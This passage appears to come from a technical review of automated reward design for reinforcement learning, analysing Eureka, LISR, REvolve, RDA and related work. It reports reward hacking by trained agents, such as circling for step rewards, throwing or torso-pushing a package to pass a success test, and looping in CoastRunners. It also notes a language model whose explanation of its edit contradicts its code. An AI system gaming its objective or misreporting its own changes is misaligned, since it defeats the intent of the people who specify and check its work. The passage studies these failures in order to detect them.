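The two published scores for the speed penalty are not enough to distinguish these cases. Each comes from a single training run, the best of its batch. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs on ShadowHand was 1.34 with the expert reward and 2.32 with Eureka's, so the difference of 1.14 between the two scores is well within normal variation. Detecting a real difference of that size with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take roughly 20 to 65 runs per version. Three versions would take 60 to 195 runs, fewer than the 400 candidates that Ma and colleagues allowed for each task.

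Ma and colleagues' ablations remove parts of the search, such as reward reflection, but do not remove terms from the finished rewards. RF-Agent, the tree search by Gao and colleagues, comes slightly closer to testing individual terms because some of its edits change only a reward's structure or only its weights, which produces pairs of rewards that differ in a limited way. But each reward normally gets one training run, which is too few to judge a small effect.

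An unusual term is also weaker evidence of discovery when the language model was instructed to produce one. Chang and colleagues use an Explorer prompt to tell the model to diverge from the best rewards so far and put less emphasis on stable training. Some odd terms in the final reward may therefore come from that instruction and contribute nothing to fitness.

### Evolved formulas

Genetic programming produces rewards without comments or explanations, so the only way to understand them is to work out what they compute. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied genetic programming to Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a small language called Push, produced rewards that used only the agent's hunger and thirst. Agents trained on these rewards ate more than agents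 trained on the best reward from Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search. Niekum's explanation is that PushGP could use any number, while the exhaustive search could only try values from a fixed list.

Niekum then also gave the programs the agent's position. Progress was slower for about ten generations because the extra variables made the search space much larger, but the final reward was slightly better. In other runs, Niekum added two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random integer from 0 to 4. Progress slowed only a little, so Niekum concludes that the search learned to ignore them.

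The paper shows fitness curves but no evolved programs, so it is unclear whether the programs left out the random inputs or used them in ways that made no difference. In a short 2011 account, Niekum, Spector and Barto also leave the experimental results to their full report.

*Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for an evolved reward, which shows that this distinction matters. The paper's system, LISR, evolves reward formulas with at most three layers of operations, such as addition, cosines, comparisons and gates. Some neural networks train on these rewards while others evolve directly, and LISR ranks all of them by their total score in the game.

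The printed example is for PixelCopter, a game in which a helicopter has to fly past blocks. It takes seven variables that describe the helicopter and its surroundings, s₀ to s₆, and the agent's action, a. In condensed form, it reads

```
p      = smaller of tan(cos(s4)) and cos(s3)
x1     = -|a - p|
q      = largest of 1, s2, a, s0*s6, s5*(s6 - 1), ...
x2     = q/10 or a*a, depending on the sign of s0
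z      = 1 if x1 equals x2, otherwise 0
reward = smaller of a/10 and z
```

Sheikh and colleagues write that it "appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positional variables", though they also say they cannot claim that it is interpretable. Working through the code by hand shows that the positions have no effect:

1. x1 is minus an absolute value, so it is never above 0.
2. q is at least 1, so q/10 is at least 0.1. The alternative, a², is never below 0.
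3. x1 and x2 can therefore be equal only if both are 0, which requires a = 0.
4. If a = 0, the reward is the smaller of 0 and z. Since z is 0 or 1, the reward is 0 either way.
5. For any other action, z = 0, so the reward is the smaller of a/10 and 0.

Sheikh and colleagues count 22 operations in the formula, but it reduces to min(a/10, 0). If the game numbers its actions from 0 upwards, as is common, the reward is 0 at every step and the agent cannot learn from it.

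Yet Sheikh and colleagues report that agents with only symbolic rewards reached the maximum performance on PixelCopter. Perhaps the printed code differs from the code that ran, or the network had learned to play under an earlier formula. Choosing the best of many networks by game score may also account for most of the performance. Training the same population with a constant reward would test this last explanation.

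The same control would help interpret LISR's other results. On three of four MuJoCo tasks, LISR did substantially better than evolution alone, and Sheikh and colleagues credit the discovered rewards. But symbolic rewards alone did poorly on those tasks, so the benefit depends on how the two groups of networks work together.

### A reward for cooperation in Pong

A much smaller search space makes it possible to check every candidate. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) divided the Pong screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each reward function assigns 0 or 1 to each region, and at every step the agent receives the value for the region the ball is in, so there are only eight possible functions. Each can be written as three digits, one per region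 in that order. For example, 001 gives 1 only when the ball is behind the agent's paddle.

The agents learned by DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. After every million steps, the search removed the worst reward for each of three goals, until one remained for each:

| Goal | Surviving reward | Where the ball must be for the agent to receive 1 |
|---|---|---|
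| Win points | 100 | Behind the opponent's paddle |
| Lose points | 000 | Nowhere |
| Keep the ball in play | 110 | Anywhere except behind the agent's own paddle |

Muszyński and colleagues consider 110 a surprising choice for keeping the ball in play, since 010 seems more natural, but 110 amounts to an ordinary penalty for letting the ball past. It gives 1 at every step except while the ball is behind the agent's paddle. Subtracting 1 from every step turns this into a penalty of 1 while the ball is behind the paddle and 0 otherwise, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy in a game that simply continues.

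Reward 110 is also not clearly better than 010 at the goal for which it was selected. Over eight tests, both averaged about 187 steps per point. After 8 million steps, 110 led by 253 to 181, but after 9 million, 010 led by 229 to 223. A search that ended a million steps later could have chosen 010, the obvious reward. 110 did win more points, averaging 180 per test against 86 for 010.

The reward selected for losing, 000, is always zero, so it gives the agent nothing to learn from. Agents with this reward lost an average of 1,342 points per test, compared with 981 for random moves, and almost never won a point. Such a reward can survive selection because a network without useful feedback already loses almost every point.

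### What GPT-4 changed in expert rewards

Eureka's human-initialised runs, in which the search starts from the expert reward, make it easier to see what the machine contributes. Ma and colleagues print two examples of a single revision. In the kettle task, the right hand holds a kettle, the left hand holds a bucket, and the agent has to bring the spout to the bucket. The expert reward is

1 + u − R − L, where u = 0.5 − 2D if R and L are both below 0.7, and 0 otherwise

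R is the sum of the distances of the right hand's five fingers from the kettle handle, L is the same sum for the left hand and the bucket handle, and D is the distance between the spout and the bucket handle. GPT-4's revision is

5u − 3(1 − e^(−0.1R)) − 2(1 − e^(−0.1L)), where u = 1 − 2D under the same condition

This revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. In the expert's version, if the hands take hold of both handles while D is 0.4, u falls from 0 to −0.3, so the agent loses reward for making progress. Passing this gate increases the reward only if D is already below 0.25. In GPT-4's version, it increases the reward whenever D is below 0.5, and at 0.4 the agent gains 5 × 0.2 = 1.

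The training record for the expert reward fits this explanation. The average of L mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1.0, just outside the gate, and the success rate never exceeded 1%. Replacing 0.5 with 1 in u may have mattered more than anything else in GPT-4's revision, although GPT-4 described it as a slight adjustment. The revision also made the spout's distance much more important. Near the gate, a small change in D counted about twice as much as the same change in R under the expert's reward, and about 36 times as much under GPT-4's. Training on the expert reward with only the constant changed would show which edit mattered most.

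CatchUnderarm, whose success rate rose from 33% to 64%, is a stranger case. GPT-4 noted from the training record that the orientation error, θ, hardly changed. It stayed between 2.16 and 2.27 radians, and the average angle between two random orientations works out to 2.21, so the agent was evidently not controlling the object's orientation at all. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part alone, but its code lowered the coefficient of θ from 0.2 to 0.1 and raised the coefficient of distance from 10 to 12.5.

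The mistake may have helped. The revised reward gives more weight to the object's position, and success probably depends mainly on position, since agents could succeed with the object in a random orientation. Some of the improvement may be luck, because success under the expert reward fluctuated during training, falling from a peak of 33% to 3% by the last recorded checkpoint.

Ma and colleagues suggest that people are better at choosing variables than at shaping them, because choosing is mostly common sense while shaping takes experience with reinforcement learning. Both printed revisions fit this suggestion, since they keep every variable and change only constants, weights and squashing functions.

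Two examples are weak support, however. A search that starts from an expert's reward is likely to keep the expert's variables, because they are in the code GPT-4 is given to improve. The orientation error in CatchUnderarm may also be a poor variable for that success test. When Eureka designed the drawer reward from scratch, it left out two of the expert's variables, and the result outperformed the expert's reward.

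A direct test would keep the expert's formula and let a search change only its numbers. If that achieved most of Eureka's improvement over the expert's reward, the expert's variables must have been good enough. Faust and colleagues (2019) improved on the standard rewards by tuning the numbers alone, which suggests that this may be the case.

### How readable the rewards are

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka's rewards as white-box code, unlike rewards that a neural network computes. The code is short, with descriptive names, comments and a separate value for each term. A reader can follow the drawer reward in a minute or two.

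The names and comments are not always reliable, though. Besides the speed penalty and the false comment about quaternions, one ShadowHand reward defines a constant called rotation_temp, with a comment that it scales the rotation reward, but never uses it. "Temperature" also has two meanings. Raising it makes the term sharper in the drawer reward, where it multiplies a variable, but flatter in a humanoid reward, where it divides one.

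Human-written rewards have similar problems and often less explanation. The kettle reward has no comments, and its threshold of 0.7 is unexplained. Its main term, up_rew, measures the distance between the spout and the bucket handle, although the name suggests lifting. Some variables with "rew" in their names are distances that the code subtracts. But the expert who wrote the code can say what a number was for, whereas GPT-4's explanation of its CatchUnderarm reward contradicts the code.

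Bai and colleagues describe genetic programming as a way to generate interpretable solutions. Sheikh and colleagues make the more cautious claim that LISR's formula is easier to analyse than the system they compare it with, which uses three neural networks with 5,634 parameters. This claim is fair because a person can simplify the PixelCopter formula exactly in five steps, even though it is misleading at first sight. Doing the same with thousands of network parameters is impossible in practice.

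Gao and colleagues' RF-Agent uses the reasoning stored with each reward to plan later ones, so an inaccurate explanation could misdirect the rest of the search. The researchers note that the explanation and the code can diverge when the model corrects a bug or makes a mistake, and they added a step to bring the two back into agreement.

A person can also check a term without training anything by calculating its value at several points across its range, including the extremes. Calculating the ShadowHand penalty at three speeds is enough to show that it shrinks when it should grow.

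## Terms that agents exploit after training

Calculating a term's values shows what it rewards, but not what a trained agent will do to earn that reward. Eureka's velocity penalty fades with speed, a flaw that may have been harmless, while a term that looks reasonable can teach an agent to walk in circles. Reward hacking is earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. In an automated search, the outcome depends on whether the flaw is in the reward function or in F.

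### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the fitness function

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flawed reward function for DoorKey-8×8, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the function, which included a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts. The reward for reaching the goal was at most 1, so the agent could get as much from 50 steps in any direction. If F is the success rate, this reward function will score poorly, and an outer loop will discard it as soon as another candidate does better.

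A flaw in F has the opposite result. In a package-delivery task from the benchmark HumanoidBench, a humanoid robot is supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The benchmark's test for success is

horizontal distance from package to target < 0.1 m

The test ignores how the package got there, how fast it is moving and how high it is. The attempt ends as soon as the package passes, so a package flying over the target would count as delivered. The package is a cube 80 cm wide, but its listed density gives a weight of only about 2.6 kg, light enough to throw. An agent that throws it accurately gets a perfect F, and the outer loop keeps the reward that trained it to throw.

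| Behaviour after training | Low F | High F |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer wanted | F is too strict, and the loop discards a good reward | The reward works |
| Not what the designer wanted | The reward is flawed, and the loop discards it | F is flawed, and the loop keeps the reward |

A larger search is more likely to find a flaw in F, the score used to select rewards. Suppose 2% of candidate rewards lead to a trick that scores higher on F than any legitimate solution. A person who tries three rewards has about a 6% chance of finding such a trick, while a search with 40 candidates has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) and will select the trick if it finds one. The person would also probably notice a flying package when watching the robot, but a search that uses only F cannot.

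### Success and obedience in Reward Design Agent

Lee and colleagues built RDA, their Reward Design Agent, to catch behaviour that F misses. It has two loops like Eureka's, but it selects rewards by what the agents look like:

1. GPT-5 divides the written instruction into subtasks (seven for the package) and writes reward functions with terms for them.
2. RDA trains an agent on each reward.
3. GPT-5 looks at images from three of the agent's attempts, together with the values of the reward terms. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score.
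4. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 then uses the explanations to clarify a subtask and revise the reward.

The experiments covered 12 ManiSkill tasks, in which a robot arm moves, rolls, drags or inserts objects, and four HumanoidBench tasks, in which a humanoid delivers a package, pushes objects, opens a door and walks through it, or shoots a basketball. Each search lasted five rounds, with four candidates per round on ManiSkill and eight on HumanoidBench. Eureka used the same model, instructions and amount of training, but its feedback contained only numbers.

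Lee and colleagues measured success with the benchmarks' own tests. They measured alignment, or how well the behaviour matches the instruction, by having GPT-4.1 rate five videos of each agent four times on a scale from 1 to 5. With three training runs per reward, this gave 60 ratings per task, which they averaged and rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
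|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

RDA had higher alignment but slightly lower success than Eureka on HumanoidBench, as would be expected if some of Eureka's successes came from flaws in F. On ManiSkill the gap is small. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being short, so that numerical feedback is enough. Another possible reason is that the instructions contain fewer requirements to violate. For example, the PlugCharger instruction is only to pick up a charger and insert it, which is nearly the same as the success test.

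The expert rewards' alignment of 0.25 does not show that agents exploited them more. The grading prompt told GPT-4.1 to consider whether the agent reached the goal, so an agent that falls over gets a low rating even if it exploited nothing. Agents trained on these expert rewards nearly always failed. HumanoidBench also has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote some for the experiment, after the experts had designed their rewards. Eureka and RDA had these instructions from the start.

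The alignment scores have other weaknesses. Lee and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4.1's ratings with human ones. They write that they divided the average rating by 5, but they report a score of 0.08 for the expert reward on the package task. Dividing by 5 can't produce a score below 0.2, because the lowest rating is 1. If they actually subtracted 1 and divided by 4, RDA's 0.70 corresponds to an average rating of 3.8 and Eureka's 0.47 to 2.9. In the grading prompt, 3 means "partially correct" and 4 means "mostly correct".

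### The thrown package and the two-hand gate

Eureka's package-throwing agent had an alignment of 0.28. Lee and colleagues give two accounts of the robot trained with the expert reward. In one, it reaches the package but fails to deliver it, and in the other it delivers the package by kicking or throwing it. The first is more likely to describe its usual behaviour, because the expert rewards' average success across the four tasks was 0.08, which means their success on any one task was at most about a third.

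RDA's agents also exploited their reward at first. Within the first two rounds they delivered the package every time, but they leaned on it with their torsos, and their alignment was only 0.30. The success test counts this as delivery, so its results would not have prompted Eureka to change the reward. GPT-5 identified from the images that the robot was pushing with its upper body, and the low values of the hand-contact term confirmed this. It attributed the behavior to the reward for moving the package forward outweighing the reward for using the hands.

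GPT-5 then changed the subtask to require both palms on the rear face of the package throughout the push, and added a gate to the reward:

two-hand score = smaller of (left-hand score, right-hand score)

forward reward = old forward reward × two-hand score

If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right 0.1, their average is 0.45, but the gate multiplies the forward reward by the lower score, 0.1. A robot that pushes with its torso and keeps its hands away now gets almost no reward for moving the package. By the last round, alignment had risen to 0.68 and success was still perfect.

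The gate still has a loophole because the hand scores depend on position, not on contact. Each score is roughly exp(−5d), where d is the hand's distance from the centre of the package's rear face. A hand 5 cm short of the centre scores about 0.77 without touching anything, and a palm flat on the face but 20 cm to one side scores 0.36. A robot could hold its hands near the centre and push the package with something else. RDA could catch this in a later round if GPT-5 detected it in the images.

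GPT-5's first printed reward for the package has another flaw, which F exposes. It gives a bonus of 8 for success, which ends the attempt. A robot that leans on the package just outside the 0.1 m limit keeps collecting the other terms, which total roughly 0.4 per step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.98, a long wait yields about 0.4/(1 − 0.98) = 20, more than twice the bonus. In one published attempt, the package stops near the target by about step 312, and the robot stays pressed against the package until the attempt ends at step 499 without success. The names of the reward terms in this record don't match the printed reward, so the attempt may belong to another candidate, but the robot does stop just short, as the calculation predicts.

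In the charger task, an agent similarly lifted the charger, lined it up with the socket and held it there without pushing it in. In GPT-5's first reward, the distance term already reaches 82% of its maximum when the charger is 1 cm from its final position. GPT-5 identified the weak incentive and added a term that rises mostly within the last centimetre. A success rate of zero would also have exposed this flaw, but would not have shown where the agent stopped. RDA was the only method that solved the task.

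Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results on the charger and package tasks. Visual review made the largest difference, raising alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. More than half of full RDA's total improvement in alignment over Eureka seems to come from learning to insert the charger rather than from removing exploits. Full RDA averaged 0.84 on the two tasks and scored 0.68 on the package, so it must have scored about 1.0 on the charger. The same calculation gives Eureka about 0.34 on the charger, a task it mostly just failed.

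### Failures that a low success rate reveals

Wang and colleagues studied how to repair flaws that F does expose. They audited rewards that Haiku wrote in one attempt and describe three kinds of failure:

- **Reward flooding:** small payments at every step add up to more than the goal is worth.
- **Misunderstanding the environment:** the code confuses the numbers that stand for actions, for example, or uses variables that don't exist.
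- **Weak shaping:** the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer and hard to distinguish from slow learning.

The audit was qualitative, so it does not show how common each failure is. Misunderstandings also depended on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave the models a full description of the environment, none of the initial or final rewards used an invalid action or an undocumented variable.

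One method trains an agent for 500 attempts, then checks its average reward and success rate. If the average reward exceeds 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed, the method warns the language model about possible reward hacking. If the average reward is below 0.1 and fewer than 10% succeed, it warns about weak shaping. The language model then revises the reward function, up to three times.

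One DoorKey reward initially gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Carrying the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of attempts in the trial run. After three revisions, Haiku had removed the reward for holding the key and added a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps. The agent's success rate was then 99%.

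Wang and colleagues also tested which part of the feedback helps. The table gives average success rates on DoorKey-8×8 and on KeyCorridor, another grid world with a locked door:

| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Haiku, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised with training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised with results and a list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
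| Revised with results, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Hand-written | 100.0% | 29.2% |

The list of common failures accounts for much of the improvement on KeyCorridor, and the further gains from the warnings are not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues then gave the list to the model before its first attempt as well. They compared first attempts with revised rewards for three language models on both tasks, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model what to avoid, which doesn't require diagnosing the agent.

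The reward-hacking rule also produces false alarms. In small tests with three runs each, switching it off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The rule did more damage on two simulated running tasks that have no success test. Success there was always recorded as zero while the average reward was around 2,000, so Haiku received a warning in every round and removed useful terms in response.

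The rule also cannot detect a flaw in F. An agent that throws the package would pass because it earns a high reward and has a high success rate.

### Exploits of human-written rewards

Human-written rewards have the same kinds of flaw. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players. As with the forward-step reward in DoorKey, the agent could get more reward by repeating a rewarded action than by reaching the goal. An outer loop that used the score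 as F would have selected this reward, though using finishing position as F would have exposed the flaw.

Flaws in human-written rewards are also common in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) applied eight sanity checks to rewards from papers on self-driving cars and found problems in nearly all of them. One check calculates how likely a crash can be before driving scores worse than staying parked. In the earlier example, where a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50, driving has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below 1/6. These checks identify flaws that an agent could exploit, but they don't test whether any trained agent did so.

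Hand-written shaping can also make an agent worse without an obvious exploit. On FourRooms, a grid world where the agent must navigate between rooms, the agent succeeded 17.7% of the time with Wang and colleagues' hand-written reward, compared with 27.2% with the goal-only reward. With Haiku's revised reward, it succeeded 23.3% of the time.

None of the studies by Knox, Lee, Wang and their colleagues compares how often agents exploit human-written and machine-designed rewards under equal conditions. Knox and colleagues checked only human-written rewards, and Wang and colleagues audited only machine-written ones. Lee and colleagues tested both, but their alignment measure counts exploits and ordinary failures together, and the experts didn't know the instructions. A fair comparison would give both designers the same instructions, F and number of training runs. Judges who don't know who wrote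 each reward would then count exploits only among successful attempts, since an agent that fails has not necessarily exploited anything.

### Whether a new judge removes the flaw

If the flaw is in F, the function that scores trained agents, trying more rewards won't fix it, so several systems change who or what judges the agents. DrEureka, a follow-up to Eureka, instead adds safety instructions to the language model's prompt.

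In Ma and colleagues' experiment with typed human comments, the humanoid had learned to move forward in squat-jumps, which counted toward its F just as running did. A person described the problem and asked GPT-4 for a reward that would produce running. The 20 students' preference for the resulting agent, described earlier, is good evidence that the comments improved its gait, but it comes from one task. The method also depends on the person noticing each fault and describing it well enough for GPT-4 to fix it.

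*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) uses human judgement as the fitness function, F. It argues that someone who can write a good F for Eureka could perhaps write a good reward just as easily. That does not hold for opening a drawer, where F is a single comparison and the reward is hard to write. The argument is more convincing for driving well, which people can recognise more easily than define.

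In each of REvolve's seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Ten people then each watch 20 pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better behaviour in each pair, for a total of 1,400 comparisons in a full search. Elo ratings turn these choices into fitness scores. The people also tick boxes to tell GPT-4 what was good and what needs work.

At the end, Hazra and colleagues asked a new group of people to compare the best agents from each method. The resulting Elo ratings were:

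| Reward | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human judgement | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, written F | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human judgement | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, written F | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

In the Elo system, an agent that leads by d points has a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of winning a comparison. On the driving task, the ratings imply that people would prefer REvolve's agent to the one trained on the expert reward about 74% of the time, even though Hazra and colleagues had tuned the expert reward's weights with an exhaustive grid search. Human judgement improved both REvolve and Eureka on all three tasks. It also raised their scores on the written F, so in these experiments better-looking behaviour did not reduce measured performance. However, the results come from only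 two random seeds, and general preferences do not show how many exploits the human judges removed.

Human judges can also miss rare mistakes. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once an hour on average, a 40-second clip has about a 1% chance of showing one. A written F that counts collisions over thousands of attempts would measure this risk better.

*ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer judgements. In each round, a language model writes six rewards, and a person watches a video of the agent trained on each one and picks the best and the worst. The model uses both choices to write the next six. Picking the best takes five comparisons and picking the worst takes four more, so five rounds need 45. Comparing the five round winners adds four, for a total of 49.

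Yu and colleagues first simulated the person by choosing according to F, then recruited five volunteers for five Isaac Gym tasks. Compared with rewards that a language model wrote without feedback, the simulated choices improved the task score by an average of 27.4% and the real ones by 18.4%. Both averages depend heavily on a flying-robot task where scores are close to zero, so small changes produce large percentages. Without that task, the averages are about 21% and 9%. The volunteers' choices followed F less closely than the simulated ones, as one would expect, but still helped.

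Preferences are more useful when nobody can write F. Yu and colleagues used ICPL to train a humanoid to jump like a person. Early agents lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump but does not look very human. Guided by two volunteers' preferences, later agents bent both legs and lowered their bodies before taking off. A clear majority of other participants preferred the resulting jump to one from a search without feedback.

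Yu and colleagues left the four-legged Anymal task out of the human experiment because people couldn't tell from a video whether the robot was following its speed commands. A written F easily measures the error between the commanded and actual speeds, so replacing it with human judgement would make evaluation of this task less accurate.

Visual review by a language model has some of the same blind spots. RDA shows GPT-5 about 20 images at a time. If these are spread evenly over a full 500-step attempt, they are 25 steps apart, and a quick movement can fall between two of them. The model can also misread the images. The automated search for Gran Turismo combines visual judgements with human feedback, which gives people a chance to correct such mistakes.

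None of these repairs is guaranteed to remove the flaw, but a judge in the outer loop is harder to exploit than a reward. The agent trains on the reward for millions of steps and can learn any trick that raises it. It never trains on the judge's score, which only selects among the few dozen or hundred rewards that the search tries. A policy that exploits the judge can therefore emerge only if one of those rewards produces it, although a language model that revises its rewards to raise the judge's score can make this more likely.

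A search can also combine judges that miss different faults. It could require a reward to do well on F and then have people or a language model watch the agents that pass. The thrown package would fail the visual check, and an Anymal that looks graceful but ignores its commands would fail F. A new judge helps in the final evaluation only if it can detect what the earlier one missed. Hazra and colleagues' new group of people corrects for the tastes of the first group, but both groups watched videos, so both would miss any fault that videos don't show.

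## Whether machine-designed rewards transfer to new learners, tasks and simulators

Each search described so far trains its candidates with one learning algorithm, usually on one task and in one simulator. A reward that wins there may do badly elsewhere. Researchers often say simply that a result "transfers", but this can mean three different things:

| Claim | What carries over | What starts afresh |
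|---|---|---|
| Reward transfer | The reward function | The policy |
| Policy transfer | The trained policy | Nothing |
| Method transfer | The search procedure | The reward and the policy |

Suppose Eureka finds a good reward for the drawer task. Training a new agent on that reward in another simulator tests reward transfer. Loading a network already trained on that reward onto a real robot arm tests policy transfer. Running Eureka again to find a reward for a different task tests method transfer.

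Success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success at the others. A search can find good rewards for 29 tasks even if none of those rewards works on another task. DERL's agents had a 65.0% success rate on types of household task they had not trained on, which is an example of policy transfer.

### Changing the learner

The best reward depends on the learner's limits, so a reward may suit one learner but not another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Nearly all of the 24 practitioners they surveyed relied on trial and error. According to Ma and colleagues, 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

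Trial and error with a single learner can produce a reward that is overfitted to that learner. Booth and colleagues define this by comparing two rewards, r₁ and r₂. If F(r, D) is the average task score that a set of learners D reaches with reward r, then r₁ is overfitted to a small set D₁ when

F(r₁, D₁) > F(r₂, D₁) but F(r₁, D) < F(r₂, D)

for some other reward r₂ and a larger set D. A "learner" here means an algorithm together with its settings and environment.

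The experiments used a version of Hungry-Thirsty in which each attempt lasts 200 steps and F counts the steps without hunger. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, changing either the discount factor γ or the learning rate α. They also trained agents on 107 human-written rewards with Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

For each learner, they ranked the rewards by score. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Leaving ties aside, two rewards picked at random stay in the same order with probability (1 + τ)/2, which gives the last column:

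| Learners compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

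How two rewards rank with one learner therefore barely predicts how they rank with another. Some of the disagreement is noise. Each score is an average over only ten agents, so the rankings would change somewhat even if the same learner were tested again.

Some individual differences are too large to be noise. One reward gives −1 in every state except the one with neither hunger nor thirst, which gives 0.1. In 1,000 new training runs per setting, agents avoided hunger on about 1–5% of steps with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and on 22–25% with γ = 0.8. This may be because the agent's estimates take much longer to settle with γ = 0.99, where a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to −100, than with γ = 0.8, where it adds up to −5.

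The results were most similar for PPO and A2C. The best of the 107 rewards for both was F itself, which gives 1 for each step without hunger. In each of the other five pairs of algorithms, the best reward for one differed from the best reward for the other.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour to train the best agent they could. Each person chose the algorithm, its settings and the reward, and tried about four rewards on average. The researchers later trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on all these rewards with standard settings. They counted a person's final reward as overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, one of that person's discarded rewards led to at least 20,000 more steps without hunger out of a million. By this measure, 15 of 22 people (68%) had overfitted their reward. One of them discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with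 DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

This measure is easy to meet, because the threshold is only 2% of the steps and only one of the three algorithms has to reach it. It also leaves out the person's own algorithm and settings, so it does not show whether the submitted reward was better under those conditions. Some of the 15 may simply have picked a worse reward.

A machine designer could overfit to the learner more than these people did, because it chooses among dozens or hundreds of candidates that all train with the same learner. Eureka's results don't show whether this happens, since Ma and colleagues used the same PPO settings for all the final rewards on a given task. They cite the dependence on the learner as a reason for reward reflection, which gives GPT-4 feedback on how well PPO is improving each term. This feedback helps GPT-4 fit the reward to PPO, but it may make the reward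 less suitable for other algorithms.

Some automated systems rely on reward transfer between learners without testing it. Booth and colleagues point out that systems such as the one Chiang and colleagues used to evolve navigation rewards in 2019 usually search for a reward first. They then fix it and search for other parts of the design, such as the neural network's architecture. Each new architecture is a new learner, so the fixed reward may no longer be the best. Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and these other parts together.

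### Learned rewards for different agents

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, found that a reward can help learners it was not designed for. Their reward function is a recurrent neural network, a type of network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. It reads the agent's whole history, across many attempts, and outputs a reward at each step. They trained it as follows:

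1. Start a lifetime with a random policy and a randomly chosen task.
2. Let the agent update its policy several times, using only the network's rewards.
3. Calculate how a small change to each of the network's weights would have altered those updates, and with them the task reward that the agent earns over the rest of its life.
4. Adjust the weights to increase that amount, and repeat from step 2 until the lifetime ends. Then start a new lifetime with the same reward network.

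In one grid world, the goal is invisible and stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts. A good reward encourages the agent to visit new squares until it finds the goal, then to go straight there in later attempts. The reward network needs the agent's history because a square should earn a reward on the first visit but not on the fiftieth.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the learned rewards to agents that had different learning algorithms, different sets of actions, or environments with altered dynamics. The rewards still worked, while methods that transferred a policy did not generalise well. They explain that a reward captures what an agent should achieve, while a policy captures how to do it. If the actions for left and right are swapped, an agent following a trained policy walks the wrong way, but a reward for visiting new squares still makes sense. The disadvantage is that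 a new agent has to spend time learning from the reward before it benefits.

This is reward transfer, and it is compatible with Booth and colleagues' results. They tested whether the ranking of rewards stays the same when the learner changes, whereas Zheng and colleagues tested whether a reward still helps. A reward could fall from 1st to 500th among 5,196 and still be much better than the sparse reward. Zheng and colleagues also trained their reward on many random policies and tasks, while Eureka selects a reward on a single task. Booth's and Zheng's studies both used small grid worlds, so neither shows how well a reward for a robot would transfer.

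### Changing the task or the environment

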